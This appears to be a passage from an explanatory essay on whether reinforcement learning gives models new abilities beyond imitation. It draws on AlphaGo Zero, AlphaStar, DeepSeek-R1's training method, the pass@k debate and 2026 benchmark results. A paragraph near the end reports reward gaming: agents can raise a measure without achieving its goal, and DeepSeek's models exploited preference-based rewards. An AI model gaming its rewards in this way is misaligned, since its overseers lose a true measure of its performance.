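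For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design on human games. This network played better at first and always predicted human moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached the highest rating in the team's tournament.

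| Program | Used human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, without looking ahead | no | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master is the closest comparison because it used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but also trained on human games. It lost their match 89–11. Master also used hand-designed features of the position, so the human games may not explain why it was weaker. But AlphaGo Zero clearly didn't need them. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned "ladders", a type of capture that people are taught in their first lessons, only late in training.

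### StarCraft needed the human games

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained their program AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200.

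When trained only to imitate human players, AlphaStar averaged a rating of 3,699 on StarCraft II's official ladder. That was above 84% of players but about 2,500 points below the players whose wins it was trained on last. Like Allie in chess, it copied strong players' choices without becoming nearly as strong. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, its ratings with the game's three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of players.

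In a smaller experiment on a single map, Vinyals and colleagues varied how AlphaStar used human games. A program that never acts has a rating of 0 in this experiment.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human games | 149 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator's play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

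In StarCraft, a program trained by reinforcement learning (RL) without human games did worse than the easiest built-in opponent. Starting RL from a program trained to imitate human games improved only slightly on that program. Larger gains required keeping the program close to human play throughout training. A program that has learned to fight with ground troops plays worse when it first tries aircraft, so if it learns only by trial and error, it abandons aircraft long before it learns to use them well. Human games contain the whole strategy, including the thousands of steps before it works.

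AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, and the rules determine what position each one leads to. That lets a program look ahead from the start of training. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and couldn't see most of what its opponent was doing.

Both games are still much easier to learn by trial and error than most human work. The winner is always clear, a computer can easily play millions of games, and self-play provides an opponent of about the right strength. Someone drafting a contract may wait ten years to find out whether a clause was a mistake.

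### Marking a language model's answers

Some language-model tasks nearly meet these conditions. A computer can check an answer to a mathematics problem against the known answer, or run a program against its tests.

*DeepSeek-R1* uses a method called group relative policy optimization. The model attempts each question several times, and the method scores each attempt against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

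Here *r_i* is the reward for attempt *i*, *G* is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with a positive *A_i* more likely and those with a negative *A_i* less likely, in proportion to the size of *A_i*.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to factorise 8051 and gets 2 right, one by noticing that 8051 is 8100 − 49 and the other by a lucky guess. Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. Subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of about 2.65 and each wrong attempt −0.38. The lucky guess gets the same score as the difference of squares. But guessing will usually fail on similar numbers such as 4891, where the difference of squares works again, so training over many questions favours that method.

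If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds on average once in 100 attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16. If it succeeds once in 10,000, the chance is 0.16%. This kind of RL therefore depends on what the model could do before RL began.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known test of how far reinforcement learning can go. DeepSeek started with a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek prompted the model only to think before answering, within set markers, and rewarded it for correct answers and correct formatting. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

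Reinforcement learning (RL) raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a vote among several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew much longer because it learned to check its work and try other approaches, though it was shown no examples of this during RL. Partway through training, it began to use the word "wait" far more often. When DeepSeek started again with a small set of examples of more human-like thinking, the AIME score fell to 59.0%. Further training raised it to 79.8% in the finished R1.

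But *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model had already been trained on a great deal of worked reasoning in mathematical and programming text. The paper says this let the model produce plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out the good ones. That description leaves open whether RL taught the model anything new.

### New ability or better odds?

One way to find out is to give the base model many more attempts. Researchers use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

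$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. If RL raises its success rate to 90%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem before RL.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared several open models before and after RL. On mathematics, the RL-trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. The pattern was the same on programming problems and problems with pictures, though the starting models in those comparisons had already received some further training.

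RL can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and RL raises this to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate rises from 10% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both and the trained model only one. In one of the team's training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

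Guessing might explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the RL-trained model had one for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, after they set aside an ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the programming results show the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

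In a test on only two problems, they also measured the probability that a base model would write each of the RL-trained model's solutions. These probabilities were about the same as those of the base model's own most likely solutions. The trained models' outputs were less varied, but that didn't fully explain the reversal, because raising the sampling temperature didn't close the gap. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning stayed ahead of its base model at every *k* they tried.

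A high pass@256 is much less useful in practice than it may sound, because something still has to pick out a correct attempt from as many as 255 wrong ones. We wouldn't say that a student who gets a sum right once in 256 tries knows how to do it. The finding strongly suggests that these RL runs mostly made existing solutions more likely, but it would be wrong to conclude that the base models were already as capable as the trained ones.

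### Longer training and stricter marking

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the result. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue from their ProRL project that it can. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they claim that prolonged RL made it possible to solve some problems that the base model couldn't, even with extensive sampling. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected to the measure itself. They counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, used another model to check the reasoning, and reported that RL then helped at every value of *k*. That standard is sensible, but it depends on how reliably the other model spots bad reasoning.

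Another reply is that RL teaches models to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems, joined so that the answer to one became part of the next, and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights got 69.4% of these chains right, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original separate problems, and a model with 30 billion weights improved from 58.5% to 78.4%. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they show that the models became better at long chains, but the models might already have been able to solve them given enough tries.

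Results from controlled experiments are more mixed. *Select and Improve* (2026) used invented arithmetic problems, which let the researchers control which examples a model saw before RL. RL on problems with three to five parts taught the model to solve them if the earlier examples included some two-part problems, but brought no improvement if those examples covered each skill only separately. According to the paper, this conflicts with an earlier experiment in which RL taught a model to combine skills it had only learned one at a time. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on separate mathematical skills improved those skills, but the gains often did not carry over to problems that needed two of them. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

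Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's test scores without improving its reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the gain from short RL runs to better formatting, and reports a modest improvement in reasoning after longer runs. The paper describes 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the model without RL solved all 29. These problems are easy, though, so they are unlikely to show RL creating new abilities, even if it can.

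A model can also fail by running out of tokens before it reaches an answer. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore credits RL with new knowledge only on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. This standard can still overstate what RL adds, because a base model with a 5% success rate would fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. Even so, the paper concludes that RL mostly helps models finish and answer reliably, and rarely extends what they can solve.

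Other recent papers examine how much the outcome of RL depends on pre-training. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which RL tended to concentrate on patterns the model had already learned in pre-training. Changing the mixture of pre-training text changed which behaviour RL strengthened. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that training mainly teaches them when to do so. It also cites a finding that starting a Qwen model's response with a word such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from RL.

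The clearest recent exception is *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which applied RL to models partway through pre-training. On school problems this raised both pass@1 and pass@32, so the models solved a wider range of problems and solved them more reliably. But models with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher one afterwards. The models also had only 32 attempts at each problem, far fewer than the hundreds at which Yue and colleagues found the base models ahead.

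### Where better odds become a new ability

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, so every possible proof is already in the base model's distribution before RL begins, and how unlikely a proof is matters more than whether it is in the distribution. This is a problem for an argument, reported in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), that RL can't create ability because it never makes a model produce tokens from outside the base model's distribution.

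Small improvements at each step can make a large difference to a long solution. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 99.9%, the model will complete the proof 90% of the time. Measured by pass@256, RL has created a new ability, even though the right choice at every step was already the base model's most likely choice.

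Both sides can therefore be right about the same model. RL may add little new at any single step and still let the model finish long tasks that the base model never would. This fits what the same survey presents as the current consensus, that RL is most likely to produce new behaviour near the edge of what the base model can do. RL needs some successes to reinforce, and a model that succeeded at each step only 10% of the time would practically never complete 100 steps in a row.

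### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, say they think imitation will soon matter much less. They accept that human data gave language models their breadth and that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently. But they argue that it is unlikely to go beyond people in many important fields, because the best human text is running out and doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. Experience, by contrast, becomes more instructive as the learner improves, as it did for AlphaGo Zero.

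"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as its main mathematical example. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 proofs that people had written in a formal language, then generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning, with a computer checking them. The paper also warns that an imitator inherits the errors of its time, and that correcting them takes experiments. Mastroianni's hypothetical ancient Greek AI, for example, takes the moon for a god.

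Silver and Sutton also want to change where rewards come from. If an expert judges cake recipes by reading them, a model can't learn to write recipes that are better than the expert can recognise, but it can if people bake the cakes and report how they taste. They suggest rewards based on heart rates, exam results, profits and measurements of carbon dioxide. They also want agents to keep learning from these rewards over months or years, which current models with fixed weights don't do.

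Getting enough of this experience is difficult in practice. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, and a computer marked each one. If a health assistant gave each person one piece of advice and checked their resting heart rate three months later, it would need 5.3 million people to collect as many results in that time. An agent can also learn to improve the measurement without achieving the goal it stands for. DeepSeek found that its models began to exploit rewards based on predicted human preferences, so it used those rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage.

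Learning from experience also needs a starting point. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL systems mastered closed problems with precise rewards but not open-ended ones, and that training on human data offered a way around this. Without imitation, RL made no progress in Minecraft and very little in StarCraft. A language model with random weights would do even worse. If it chose evenly among 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular ten-token answer on average once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Human proofs made up about a thousandth of AlphaProof's total, but it learned from them first, when it had no other way to find a proof worth learning from.

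This argument gives good reason to think that imitation is useful at the start, but little reason to think that it limits what an agent can learn later. Once an agent succeeds fairly often, it can learn things from its own attempts that nobody has written down. AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences show that trial and error can lead to such discoveries, at least where the rewards are exact.

### How far combined systems had come by autumn 2026

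ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of François Chollet's puzzles, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to work out what to do. People can solve all of these environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports two scores for Astra from different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on one that lets it use OpenAI's own tools for managing what stays in its context window. The 62.7% is the figure to compare with earlier models' scores. The gap shows how much a system's performance can depend on software outside its weights.

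Scores rose just as sharply in mathematics. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, launched in July 2025 with a best score of about 5%. According to QbitAI (September 2026), Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Astra's score is for a corrected set of problems. Epoch had found errors in 42% of the full FrontierMath collection and issued a new version, which cut the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. The errors may have lowered the early scores, but they can't account for a rise this large.

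On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that they include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

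When a proof passes the check, mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and judge whether the result is new and worth having. If a good share of the manuscripts hold up, they will be evidence that a system first trained to predict text can find things nobody had written, and much stronger evidence than any benchmark.

These results support the claim that imitation is a sufficient base for further training, at least in mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because each test has a definite right answer or goal. A computer can mark answers to FrontierMath problems and check Lean proofs, so RL suits these tasks for much the same reason it suits Go.

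Astra's results can't show what imitation would achieve by itself, because Astra's training also included RL. To separate the contributions, researchers would need to give Astra's base model the same problems and tools, and many attempts at each problem, as Yue and colleagues did with much smaller models. If the base model solved most of the problems within 256 attempts each, imitation would deserve much of the credit for the range of problems Astra can solve, and RL for how reliably it solves them. If the base model solved almost none, RL would have done more than bring out what the base model could already do.
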